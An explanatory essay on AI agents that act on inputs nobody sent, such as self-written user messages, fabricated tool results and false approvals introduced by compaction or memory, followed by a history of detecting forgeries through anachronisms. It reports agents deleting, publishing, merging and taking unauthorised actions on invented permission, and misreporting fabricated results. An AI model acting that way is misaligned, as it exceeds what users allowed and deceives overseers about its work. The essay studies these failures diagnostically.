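# Anachronisms as evidence that a long-running AI agent has invented its context

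## What does it mean for an agent to invent its context?

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that works through a task in many steps and uses other software along the way. A person might ask one to move a company's records to a new database and come back the next morning. In sessions that long, agents sometimes act on things that never happened, such as an instruction that no user typed or a test result that no program returned. Some of this material carries dates that make no sense. Historians call a detail that does not fit the time its source supposedly comes from an anachronism, and they have long treated anachronisms as marks of forgery. Whether an anachronism in an agent's log is also evidence of invention depends on what text is in the model's input, who put it there, and how the model gets the date.

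### The context and its speakers

A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes its next words. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the main parts as system instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and the message history. The software that calls the model has to supply all of this with every request. According to *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, Slack's account of its security agents, language model interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the software resends the message history each time. A complex investigation at Slack can take hundreds of requests. The model has no separate memory of earlier requests against which to check the history it receives.

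A model receives a chat as one long text, not as the separate messages that appear on a screen. Role tags in the text mark whether each passage comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two models built from the same base that use quite different tags. One puts the user's words between a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a speaker label before each passage. If a developer leaves out the tag that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

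A message's role also determines whether the model should follow instructions in it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a model should follow a user's instruction unless a higher authority overrides it, while tool output and the model's own earlier messages carry no authority by default. An invented user message can therefore do more damage than invented tool output, such as a weather report. The application, not the model, sets each message's role. But the role is still weak evidence of who wrote a message, because developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote and may use the user role for data of all kinds.

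### Tool results and summaries

A model cannot run tools itself. To read a file or run a search, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. Other software carries out the operation and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. OpenAI's format gives tool results their own role, but in the loop described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's software returns them in a message with the user role. A "user" message in the log of a Claude session may therefore contain nothing a person typed.

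According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each tool call has a unique identifier, which is used later to match the result to the call. Some results reach the model without going through the developer first. For web searches and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and normally gives the output to the model before the developer receives the response.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so long sessions outgrow its context. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long session history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and a developer can keep the latest turns word for word. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs when it compacts a session, and discards redundant tool outputs. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction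 can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

A user's approval in the second hour may survive into the ninth only as a line in a summary the model wrote. If that line is wrong or has lost its date, the agent may have nothing in its context to correct it. OpenAI's version is also harder to inspect from outside, because OpenAI encrypts the item that carries the earlier history forward and describes it as opaque and not meant for human reading. An investigator would need the original messages, if anyone kept them.

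### Where an agent gets the date

Nothing described so far includes a clock, so the model depends on someone writing the current date into its context. Otherwise, it can only estimate the date from its training. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff, and people keep using the model for months or years after that.

The simplest way to tell a model the date is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the context. A sample prompt that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of 28 June 2025. Without the current date, nothing in the prompt would directly show that a year had passed since the training data ended.

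Software can also timestamp messages as they come in. OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through WhatsApp, puts the weekday, date, time and time zone in front of a message, and can add the number of seconds since the previous one. It also supplies the date and time zone on every turn, but not a live clock. Another version of the OpenClaw documentation describes a design in which the system prompt gives the time zone but not the date or time. This design omits the clock to save money and time, because a constantly changing prompt would keep the software from reusing text that the model has already processed. The agent then has to call a status tool to get the current time. Otherwise, it has only the timestamps on past messages and whatever it can infer from them.

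An agent also picks up dates incidentally, from file names, log lines and old emails, and most of these are not the current date. An agent halfway through an archive from 2023 may have hundreds of dates in its context, with the current date appearing only once, many pages back.

### An approval from the previous year

In a hypothetical session, a user asks an agent on the morning of 9 November 2026 to clear unused tables out of a sales database, and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent runs queries for six hours and finds forty tables that nobody has opened in two years. It then writes in its notes that the user approved the deletions on 9 November 2025, and deletes all forty.

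If nobody approved anything, the approval is an invented input, meaning a message, tool result or event that the agent treats as received although nothing outside the agent supplied it. The agent may have written out the whole message or only referred to one in passing. Both count as invented inputs because they have no outside source. The definition does not assume any explanation of why models produce them.

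Four other errors could leave the same sentence in the notes.

The user may have approved the deletions that afternoon, and the agent may have recorded the wrong year. In that case, the agent's output contains a wrong fact, but its input was real. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination in agents, gives an example of an unfounded answer that doesn't involve an invented message. An agent had to ask a colleague for approval to delete some code repositories. When an unexpected question came up in the conversation, the agent answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in its context. The agent made up this estimate, but it did not act as though someone had sent it that figure.

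An agent can also invent context by attributing real text to the wrong speaker. For example, it might draft "approved, go ahead" as a sample reply and, hours later, treat that line as the user's approval.

A third possibility is that the agent opened an old ticket in which, on 9 November 2025, the user approved a clean-up of different tables. The date is then correct, but the agent has misread a real input. Zhang and colleagues describe a misreading with worse consequences. An agent had to send password notices to two people, and its attempt to switch from Mike Chen's message window to Mark Johnson's failed. The screen still showed the conversation with Mike, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

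Finally, an outsider may have planted the approval, for instance in a comment field that the agent was sure to read. OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a third party can mislead a model. Planted text may be entirely false, but the agent did receive it.

Most research calls several of these errors hallucination. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a 2025 survey, uses the term for fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. Zhang and colleagues define it more strictly, separating hallucinated actions from actions that are merely wrong, such as a click on the wrong page by an agent that does not know the software. Their definition still covers both fabricated and misperceived information, so the invented approval and the misread ticket would both count as hallucinations.

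The closest match to an invented input is a category in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software. Its instructions for judging errors define a "context hallucination" as a reference to information that is absent from the session trace, the prompt and the software's responses. False claims that the agent performed an action or finished a task are classified separately, and invented parameters, such as timestamps, have their own category. Separating invented parameters from invented context is useful for the database session, because an agent can invent a date without inventing the message it belongs to.

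The difference in definitions limits what the available figures can show. At Slack, one agent reviews the findings that other agents report from security data. Across 170,000 findings, it put 15.4% in the lowest band, for findings that had no supporting evidence or misinterpreted the evidence. The sample is large and comes from real work, but the reviewer is itself a language model. The 15.4% also combines inventions with misreadings and is not a rate of invented inputs.

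### Four kinds of temporal inconsistency

The wrong year in the database session is one way the times in a log can clash. The examples below, which are also made up, show others.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example from a session |
|---|---|---|
| Stale date | A date earlier than the session's real date appears as the current one | In November 2026, an agent heads its progress report "Status today, 9 November 2025" |
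| Detail too recent for its date | A source contains something that did not yet exist at its supposed date | An email with a 2024 date mentions a software version that came out in 2026 |
| Wrong order | Events appear in an order that could not have occurred | A user's reply has the time 14:02, and the question it answers has the time 14:10 |
| Impossible duration | An event takes less or more time than it could have taken | A test suite that needs forty minutes returns full results after four seconds |

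Wrong orders and impossible durations are both impossible sequences. If a log contains an impossible sequence or a too-recent detail and is otherwise accurate, the events cannot have happened as recorded. This isn't true of a stale date, since a document can really be from November 2025 and becomes an anachronism only when an agent presents it as today's. Even an impossibility shows only that something in the record is wrong, and the error may come from a clock or a summary.

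One sentence can also fall under two headings. If the agent meant that the user approved the deletions "today", its note contains a stale date. If the note means what it literally says, the approval came a year before the request, so the events are in the wrong order. The possible innocent explanations differ too. A model that has lost track of the year could easily produce the stale date, while the old ticket would explain the wrong order.

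### What an inconsistency would have to show

When a session contains a temporal inconsistency, an investigator has to judge how much more likely it makes it that the agent invented the input, and what else could explain the log. This requires knowing how often invented inputs contain such inconsistencies and how often genuine ones do. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates a likelihood ratio. If an agent writes the wrong year half the time when it reports real messages, a wrong year on an approval is weak evidence that the agent invented the approval.

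No published study appears to have measured that comparison for agents, but some engineers already rely on a version of the idea. At Slack, the agent that reviews findings must then assemble the credible ones into a single timeline, preferring logged times to inferred ones where they conflict and pointing out unexplained gaps. Slack reasons that a hallucinated finding can survive only if it fits the body of evidence better than the real observations it competes with. That is plausible for a security investigation, where thousands of independently logged events establish the sequence. But the made-up database session contains only one note, with one date, so an invented approval with the right year would have fitted the timeline. Slack reports confidence scores for its timelines, but not how many invented findings they helped catch.

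## How do agents come to act on inputs that nobody sent?

Whether an invented input has a wrong date depends partly on how the agent came to invent it. Reports from 2026 describe three main ways this happens. An agent may write the user's next message itself, make up a tool result, or pick up a doubtful claim from a summary of its own earlier work. Most of the evidence for the first two comes from individual users describing their own sessions, while researchers have tested the effect of summaries in experiments.

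### Writing the user's next message

A language model learns to continue text before it learns to hold a conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of an early model that, when asked what 1+1 is, might have replied "What is 2+2?" because that is a reasonable way to continue the text. Later training teaches the model to write only the assistant's part and to finish it with an end marker. The software stops the model at that marker and waits for the user.

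If the model asks "Shall I go ahead?" but fails to write the end marker, it may go on to write the user's answer, because an answer usually follows such a question. The software resends the history, so the next request includes that answer, which reads like an instruction from the user. If the model takes it as the user's, it may carry it out.

Dwyer (2026), a programmer who gives coding agents a lot of freedom, describes a clear case in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*. He had asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It listed five typos, then wrote that they were intentional and that the article should go out, and published it with the typos in. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent told him, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another task, it asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for cheap flights, then answered as Dwyer that the results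 were good enough and that he would check the Paris route himself.

Dwyer first noticed this behaviour on 27 January 2026. He knew the two messages were false because he hadn't typed them. Neither contains a date.

Other users reported the same thing that spring. Two of them had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message starting with the label "Human" and followed the instructions in it, some of which changed how it monitored the runs. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, 4.7. These users too could tell that they had never sent the messages, but an unattended loop may run for hours before anyone looks.

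Dwyer (2026) collected more examples in a follow-up article, *Claude mixes up who said what*. One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and claimed the user had given the order. Another asked itself whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval.

*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report, describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent had offered its user options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared as if from the user, and the agent proceeded accordingly, but the user had not sent it. The message had a complete header, with the time 9:25 AM, a time zone and the date "Wednesday, May 27, 2026". That day was a Wednesday, and the user's copy of Cursor was five days old at the time, so checking the date would have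 revealed no error.

Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The software sometimes told the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete, and this instruction looked like a user message in the conversation. The model also sometimes reproduced the labels that Cursor puts around real user messages, so its own output looked like a message from the user. Only the second fault strictly produces an invented input, because in the first the software did send the model something, even though no person wrote it. The date may have come with the labels, because a model that copies the usual message header also has to fill in a date.

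### Why would a model obey its own message?

Users have proposed several explanations for why Claude Code does this, but none has been established. One is that the model garbles the role tag that ends its turn, or misreads an earlier one, and may then keep writing as if it were the user's turn. This would fit the "Human" labels in the monitoring loops, since transcripts label each new speaker.

Dwyer first thought that Claude Code, the software around the model, was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model so confidently attributed it to him. He later added to his article that he had reasons to doubt this, because people had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, and it seemed to happen most when a conversation was near the context limit. A fault in Claude Code can't explain the ChatGPT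 cases, but two products can have similar faults, and the Cursor case shows that the surrounding software is sometimes to blame.

The explanation with the most experimental support concerns how models recognise who is speaking. Ye and colleagues put the same passages of ordinary web text inside the tags of each of five roles. They trained a simple classifier to identify the surrounding tags from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

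They then used the classifier on real conversations. In a chat about gardening, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning with the original tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole chat inside user tags. They also put the users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags. Across four models, the classifier gave these messages a 76–88% chance of being user text and never more than a 20% chance of being tool output. These models represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text tagged as a user's, and how the text sounds counts for more than the tag when they conflict.

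On this account, a model could treat "Please deploy" as the user's message because it sounds like a user, even when the tags mark it as the model's own. The experiment did not test this case. Its comparison across four models, none of them a version of Claude, used people's messages inside tool tags rather than user-like text that a model had written in its own turn. The account may also explain why the model obeys the message, but it does not explain why the model wrote it.

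The explanations are compatible, because a missing end marker could let the model write the message, and the message's style could then lead the model to obey it. To find out what happened in a particular session, an investigator would need the exact text that the software sent to the model, including its tags, and not just a screenshot of the chat. If "Please deploy" was part of an assistant message, the model misjudged who wrote it, but if it was in a user message, the software mislabeled it.

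### Making up a missing tool result

When a tool call returns an empty or incomplete result, the model still has to write something. It could report the problem, but it may instead continue with the procedure and make up the missing content.

madewithlove, a software company, published an account that follows one such case through the log. The author had set up Claude to read his incoming email, sort it, and send a short summary of each message to his phone. One Sunday, the agent alerted him to what looked like a prompt injection, a message containing hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. He searched his inbox for the email and couldn't find it. The only message from around that time confirmed his registration for a conference.

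According to the log, the trouble began when the agent looked in the wrong folder for the script that reads email, so its command failed. It then made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds, most of them simple checks of whether it could run commands at all. Several just printed a word such as "hello". Another ran the command that prints the current date and time, so the agent may well have had the correct date in its context when it invented the email.

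When the agent found the script, the email came back as a reply of about 52 KB. Claude Code saved the full reply to a file and gave the model a 2 KB preview and the file's location. The preview was misleading because it listed the size of the email's body as zero. This is normal for an email in several parts, but the parts were in the section that Claude Code had cut off, and the agent never opened the file.

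Gmail supplies the text of emails in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of plain characters, so the agent's next step was to decode the string. Because it had no string, it made up an email, encoded it, and sent the result to a real decoder. The decoder returned readable text containing a prompt injection, and the agent reported the attack to its owner.

This sequence would be hard to detect from the tool results alone. The decoder ran and returned the correct output for the text it received, so a log of the call would show a genuine result at a genuine time. But the agent had invented that text, and finding this out meant tracing the string backwards and seeing that no earlier result contained it.

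A search of the inbox first exposed the invention, and the log then showed how it had happened. Another clue was that the false email mentioned one of the author's projects, which the conference email did not. He concludes that the agent took this detail from elsewhere in its context. He also suspects that the agent invented an attack because its instructions contained so many warnings about attacks, but he says he can't prove it because the log didn't include the model's reasoning.

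A failed group of tool calls can leave a similar gap. Claude Code can run several calls at once, and when one fails, the software may cancel the others. The cancelled calls then return nothing or a notice reading "Cancelled". *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), by yurukusa, an independent user, collects several public bug reports about what happens next. The model sometimes made up the expected output, such as a successful test. In one report, it also made up an instruction from the user. In another, it began to describe results before the parallel tasks had finished.

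Timing could expose that last error if the log records when each task ended, because an agent cannot have a task's result before the task finishes. A cancelled call has no result or finishing time, so an investigator would look for a missing record rather than a wrong one. yurukusa recommends rerunning the command by itself, or reopening the file, instead of relying on the model's description.

These reports don't show how often the problem occurs. yurukusa also sells a handbook on false claims by coding agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the users yurukusa cites said the made-up results stopped when they went back from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7. But the Cursor user and the people with the monitoring loops saw false user messages while running Opus 4.7, so invented inputs also occur with the older model.

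### Summaries that turn doubts into facts

Compaction can introduce errors in a different way, because the model has to summarize its own history. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, found at least one compaction in 4.5% of 2,676 Claude sessions and in 18.4% of 1,589 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7, so a later summary often builds on an earlier one.

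The rewriting can begin with real output. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes commands in Claude Code that timed out after printing only part of their output. The summaries recorded this as a confirmed result, and the agent accepted it in later sessions without rechecking it, even after a change of model.

A tentative answer can come to be treated as settled in the same way. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compaction, includes a search for a school that fits several clues. One candidate, Emmanuel College, matched two clues and contradicted two others. In the original session, the agent did not accept it and kept searching for another 31 steps. For the test, twelve models each compacted the history up to that point. For ten of the models, most of the runs that continued from their summaries soon failed. The two quickest runs submitted an answer after two steps, having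 started from summaries that carried the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the contradictions.

Sometimes the summary contains something new. *Slipstream* (2026), which proposes a way to check summaries against what the agent did, describes a case where a summary replaced a name the agent had already confirmed, "Tom Thumb", with a made-up one. The agent then searched for the wrong name and never recovered. Nothing signalled an error during the compaction.

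Woolford and Suzuki (2026) examined the effect more closely in *Wait...what was I doing?* They used a real session in which an agent had to fix a problem with copying text from Pi, an open-source coding program. The agent decided to modify Pi's own copy function, but its history was compacted before it had written any code.

 

The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with Pi's standard summary. Pi had not given the summariser the model's reasoning, where the agent had written down its decision. Of the 35 summaries, 26 contained a flat statement that the plan was impossible, although the agent had concluded the opposite.

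Some agents then remembered this verdict as their own discovery. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a confirmation that never happened. This invented input has no date to check, only the word "earlier". Woolford and Suzuki could recognise the error because they had the full history from before the compaction.

The false verdicts don't fully explain why agents dropped the plan. Several agents overturned the verdict soon after reading it, and Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between the wording of a summary and the outcome of the run. The link looked stronger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its summaries presented the investigation as finished, and every run abandoned the plan. However, the study covers only one session, and the researchers were testing their own compaction method, which did best, with 24 of 35 runs on plan.

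In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) divided a larger sample of 667 summaries into entries and used another model to check whether each entry had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of entries for exact identifiers had no source, compared with 67.7% of items on the agent's to-do list. Sensible plans and correct restatements of the user's request also count as having no source, so the second figure isn't a rate of invention.

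Unsupported summary entries still caused failures. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of the runs, the agent took that action while carrying out an entry in its summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and another three contradicted a tool output. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found.

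If dates survive compaction more like identifiers than like plans, a false statement in a summary will often appear beside a correct date.

### Approvals that nobody gave

The most dangerous error in a summary may be recording a permission that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for this error in simulated office and coding tasks, with a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of new tasks, false approvals appeared in 1 of 1,044 summaries by one small model and in 14 of 1,094 by another. The true numbers may be higher, because the check covered only summaries that an automatic filter had selected.

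Chu then tested whether the false approvals changed what agents did. A fresh copy of the model continued each task from the summary, and in 24 of 120 runs it did something it had no permission to do. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral filler, this fell to 7 of 120. It never happened when the model had the full history instead of a summary. The effect was weaker in a later set of tasks, where replacing the false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 17 of 48 runs to 11. Chu chose the analysis behind the larger result after seeing the data. Two copies of Claude decided which approvals were false, and their agreement with a human reader was limited.

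In one of the tasks, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next copy of the model renamed the folder in two of four runs. Most of the false approvals had a similar origin. Of the 42 that Chu traced in the later tests, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve anything.

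A false approval usually had a real message behind it. An agent could give the correct date for Mehta's approval, and someone would notice the error only if they also found the withdrawal.

Invented instructions can also start in a summary. Chu cites OpenAI's reports of models that wrote instructions to themselves in their summaries during training. In one case, the next instance of the model obeyed restrictions that the previous one had made up.

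A summary's place in the context may make this worse. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that in both Claude Code and Codex, the summary becomes the latest user message. The model's own account of an approval therefore appears in the user role, whose instructions the model normally follows.

Similar errors can pass from one session to another through memory products, which store facts from past conversations for later use. Kwon (2026) tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, in *Manufactured Confidence*. When given a casual remark that a user called Alice had been promoted, both always rewrote it as a firm statement that she was an administrator. A store that kept the original words never did this. Agents that controlled access to a system wrongly granted 81% of requests when their memory stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, but between 0% and 40%, depending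 on the model, when it said she was "probably" one.

Kwon describes the rewritten remarks as confident and bearing dates. A date makes hearsay look better documented, so it could reassure an investigator who ought to be suspicious. The problem also arose without any false remark. In some sessions, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost that status in a conversation that the memory product never received. In those sessions, agents using mem0 wrongly granted 69% of requests, and agents using LangMem wrongly granted 75%.

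Repeated mentions of an old permission can lead an agent to keep relying on it even after the agent has received the change. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this with made-up purchasing records. When nobody mentioned the old permission after it had changed, the agent's memory wrongly authorised 4 of 756 requests. When two later messages repeated the old permission, the share rose to 17.5%. With four such messages it was 13.4%, so more repetition didn't always lead to more wrong authorisations. Accurate dates would help here only if the memory kept the date of the change as well as the date of the permission.

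### Three inventions in half an hour

In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the programmer therealjhuber describes a session on 30 May 2026 that combined several of these conditions. Claude Code wrote the project's changes and Codex reviewed them. The session was very long, with repeated compactions, and some tools were returning unreliable output that night. At 02:32, Claude reported that it had merged a change that Codex had rejected. It had sent the merge command together with the command to read the verdict, so it merged the change before it knew the result.

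Five minutes later, Claude wrote a description of its next change and included a warning that it had found a prompt injection while reading one of the project's documents. There had been no injection. At 02:39, before publishing the description, Claude searched for text that looked like an injection, found nothing, and withdrew the claim.

Claude repeated the claim at 02:51, when it asked therealjhuber how to proceed. It now placed the attack in a different file and quoted the command that the attack supposedly contained. therealjhuber chose to investigate, but then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched the review files, found no match, and admitted at 02:53 that it had invented the whole thing.

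therealjhuber then asked for a summary of the work that a new session could start from, and insisted that it contain no hallucinations. Claude wrote in it that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers. In fact, the command had returned an empty list. Claude found this error at about 03:01, when it read the document through.

therealjhuber suspects that the length of the session made the inventions more likely, and that the many security warnings in Claude's instructions made an attack the easiest thing to invent. The author of the email account reached the same conclusion about warnings. Neither could test the idea. The session can't separate the effects of compaction, unreliable tools and hurried commands either, and Claude itself wrote much of the account, using quotations that it had taken from the transcript.

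The transcript is clearer about how the inventions were discovered. Searches of the files disproved both versions of the attack, and a second reading exposed the false command output. The times in the transcript are in order, and none of the invented passages that therealjhuber quotes contains a date.

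## How have historians used anachronisms to expose forgeries?

People found the inventions described so far by checking an inbox, a transcript or their own memory of what they had typed, rather than by noticing a wrong date. Historians often have no such record. The author of a medieval charter is long dead, most of the archive may be gone, and sometimes only the document itself survives. Historians have therefore had to work out how to date a document from its own details, and how those details can mislead.

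### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous case is the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the emperor Constantine, who died in 337, supposedly gave Rome, Italy and the western provinces to Pope Sylvester. In the version that medieval church lawyers used (Hanover Historical Texts Project, *The Donation of Constantine*, 1922), he also hands over his palace, crown and robes, and announces that he will move his government to the East. According to Coleman (1922), in *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, at least ten popes relied on the decree, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

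Coleman's book translates the treatise that changed this. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, wrote it in 1440 while secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples. Alfonso was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory, so Valla had a reason to want the Donation false. He also insults its author on nearly every page. But anyone can check his arguments, some of which are better than others.

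In the English text on Project Gutenberg, Valla first argues that no emperor would give away half his empire, and that Constantine's sons would have begged him not to. He then turns to the wording of the decree, in which Constantine acts together with his satraps, the Senate and the people. Satraps were governors in the Persian empire, and Valla objects that he has never read of one in the councils of Rome or in any Roman province. His objection assumes that Romans under Constantine did not call their own officials satraps, and that he had read enough to know. The historian Paul Scheffer-Boichorst later supported him, finding that people in Rome began to call high officials satraps only in the middle of the eighth century.

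Valla drew a stronger argument from a place name. The decree puts the pope above four principal sees (bishops' seats), including Constantinople. Constantine supposedly issued it within days of his baptism, when the city was still called Byzantium. Later in the decree, he announces that he plans to build a city there and name it after himself. Valla pointed out that nobody could rank the bishop of a city that Constantine had not yet built. This argument depends much less on how widely Valla had read, because the two passages contradict each other.

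The passage would still be anachronistic if a copyist had replaced "Byzantium" with "Constantinople", as copyists sometimes did, because Byzantium had only a minor bishop early in Constantine's reign, and a church council did not rank the city's bishop next to the pope until 381. *The Donatio Constantini and Valla's Oratio Confronted* (Boba, 1990), a rare modern defence of much of the Donation, objects that the city had its new name by 330 and possibly by 324, but the consuls in the decree's closing date belong to the 310s.

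The decree also seems to describe an event that happened after it was written. In it, Constantine reports that he has confirmed the page with his own hands and placed it over the body of Saint Peter. Valla asked how a document could include an account of its own burial. He recalled that when he was young, he had asked someone who wrote the Book of Job. When told that Job himself had written it, Valla asked how Job could have mentioned his own death. However, a clerk could have written the sentence about the burial in advance, for a ceremony due later that day.

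The document ends with a date, 30 March in the year when Constantine was consul for the fourth time and Gallicanus was the other consul. Romans identified a year by its two consuls. In Valla's copy, Gallicanus was also consul for the fourth time. Valla thought it strange that two men would reach a fourth consulship together, but he put more weight on Constantine's leprosy, which Sylvester had supposedly just cured. Leprosy develops slowly and consuls took office in January, so Constantine must already have had leprosy when he accepted the post, which Valla considered absurd. He declared that this argument alone destroyed the document. It is one of his weakest arguments, because it works only against someone who believes the leprosy story, and Valla did not.

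A list of consuls refutes the date much more simply. Constantine held his fourth consulship in 315, with Licinius as his colleague, and Gallicanus was consul in 317, so no known year fits the decree. Valla was right that the date was false, but he used the wrong evidence against it.

### The argument from silence

Seven years before Valla, the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa rejected the Donation mainly because he could not find it mentioned anywhere else. He searched histories, papal letters and the records of church councils from the centuries after Constantine. None of them mentioned the gift, and he found popes who still treated the emperors as rulers of Rome. New Advent quotes him calling the text a "dictamen apocryphum", an apocryphal composition. Coleman thinks Cusa handled part of the subject better than Valla did.

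A lack of records is evidence that an event never happened only if somebody would have recorded it and the record would probably have survived. Both conditions clearly hold for the gift of half the Roman Empire, but the gift of a single field might have left no trace outside the charter itself.

Valla also used this kind of argument, as EBSCO notes. He asked which governors Sylvester had appointed and who had later driven them out, and noted that no historian named any. He owned many coins of Constantine and later emperors, but had never heard of one that a pope had issued as ruler in that period. His strongest evidence came from Eutropius, a historian who had fought in the emperor Julian's war against Persia. Eutropius wrote that Rome had never surrendered any part of its empire before Julian's successor gave up territory to the Persians in 363. He could hardly have written this if Constantine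 had given away the entire West a few decades earlier.

The two approaches have different weaknesses. A careful forger can avoid anachronisms but cannot easily add the event to every older history. However, a genuine private letter may appear in no other record, and such an absence does not help date a forgery. Searching an agent's logs for a missing message is a version of Cusa's method, and a stronger one if the logs are complete.

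### Comparing documents from the same office

Valla judged the Donation largely by the standards of good classical Latin, which helped him show that something was wrong with it but not where it came from. In 1681 Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, published *De re diplomatica*, which set out more systematic rules for telling genuine charters from false ones. He did so after the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck had cast doubt on some very old royal charters from the abbey of Saint-Denis, near Paris. The subject is now called diplomatics, from "diploma", an old word for a folded document.

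Many charters came from a chancery, the writing office of a king or pope, where clerks usually gave the ruler the same titles, opened and closed with the same phrases, and wrote dates in the same way. An examiner compares a doubtful charter with documents that undoubtedly came from the same office in the same years. Mabillon insisted on judging the script, wording, seal, date and other features together, so he would not have relied on a single odd word.

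The method requires a reliable way to decide which documents are certainly genuine. In the 1860s Theodor Sickel, a historian in Vienna, found one by comparing handwriting. If the same person wrote charters for two distant monasteries, that person probably worked for the king, since a forger at one monastery would have had little reason to help the other.

In 1889 Scheffer-Boichorst compared the Donation's language in detail with that of other documents. Coleman lists many words and phrases that are typical of eighth-century Italian documents, including some that seem peculiar to the papal chancery between 752 and 767. The table shows a few of them.

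| Word in the Donation | Usual classical sense | Sense in eighth-century Rome |
|---|---|---|
| *seu* | Or | And |
| *retro* | Back, or in the past | Still or again, referring to the future |
| *consul* | One of the two chief magistrates of the year | A person of a certain social rank |
| *satraps* | A Persian governor | A high Roman official |
| *banda* | None; the classical word for a flag was *vexillum* | Flags |

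Valla had noticed some of these oddities without understanding them. He mocked the author as stupid for writing *seu* ("or") where the sense required "and", not knowing that eighth-century writers often used the word this way. Once scholars had suitable documents for comparison, they could use this apparently bad Latin as evidence of when and where the forgery was written.

One passage of the full text also closely resembles part of a letter that Pope Paul I wrote in 757. Coleman concludes that the Donation probably came from the papal chancery during Paul's reign (757–767). *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* (Renna, 2014) gives a wider range, from about 757 to 800.

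### The earliest possible date

A document cannot be older than the newest thing in it. Historians call this limit a *terminus post quem*, or earliest possible date, and they use it on genuine documents as well as forgeries. Valla's treatise mentions the violent death of Cardinal Vitelleschi, which a note in the Project Gutenberg text dates to March 1440, so Valla cannot have finished the treatise before then. The manuscript that Coleman translated is dated December 1451, which is the latest possible date for the treatise.

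The earliest possible date for a document is only as certain as the detail used to establish it. The killing of a cardinal is a public event that many people recorded, and nobody could have mentioned it in advance. The date of a word's first use is much less certain, because historians know only the earliest surviving example they have found and may find an older one. The detail must also belong to the original document. Modern paper shows that a sheet is modern, but the words on it may be an honest copy of an old letter.

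The Hitler diaries show how strong this kind of evidence can be. In April 1983, the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had obtained about sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's private diaries. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written them. Less than two weeks later, West Germany's federal archives declared them forgeries. The paper contained a whitening agent first used after the war, and the bindings contained post-war synthetic fibres. *Stern* had presented the volumes as Hitler's original notebooks, so later copying could not account for the post-war materials.

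The dates of the entries would have been much less useful. Kujau had taken much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, arranged by date, so he could put real events on the right days. But he also copied some of the book's mistakes, which gave him away.

Before publication, a handwriting comparison had made the diaries seem authentic. Experts compared pages from the diaries with samples of Hitler's writing and correctly concluded that the same person had written both, but Kujau had also forged some of the samples.

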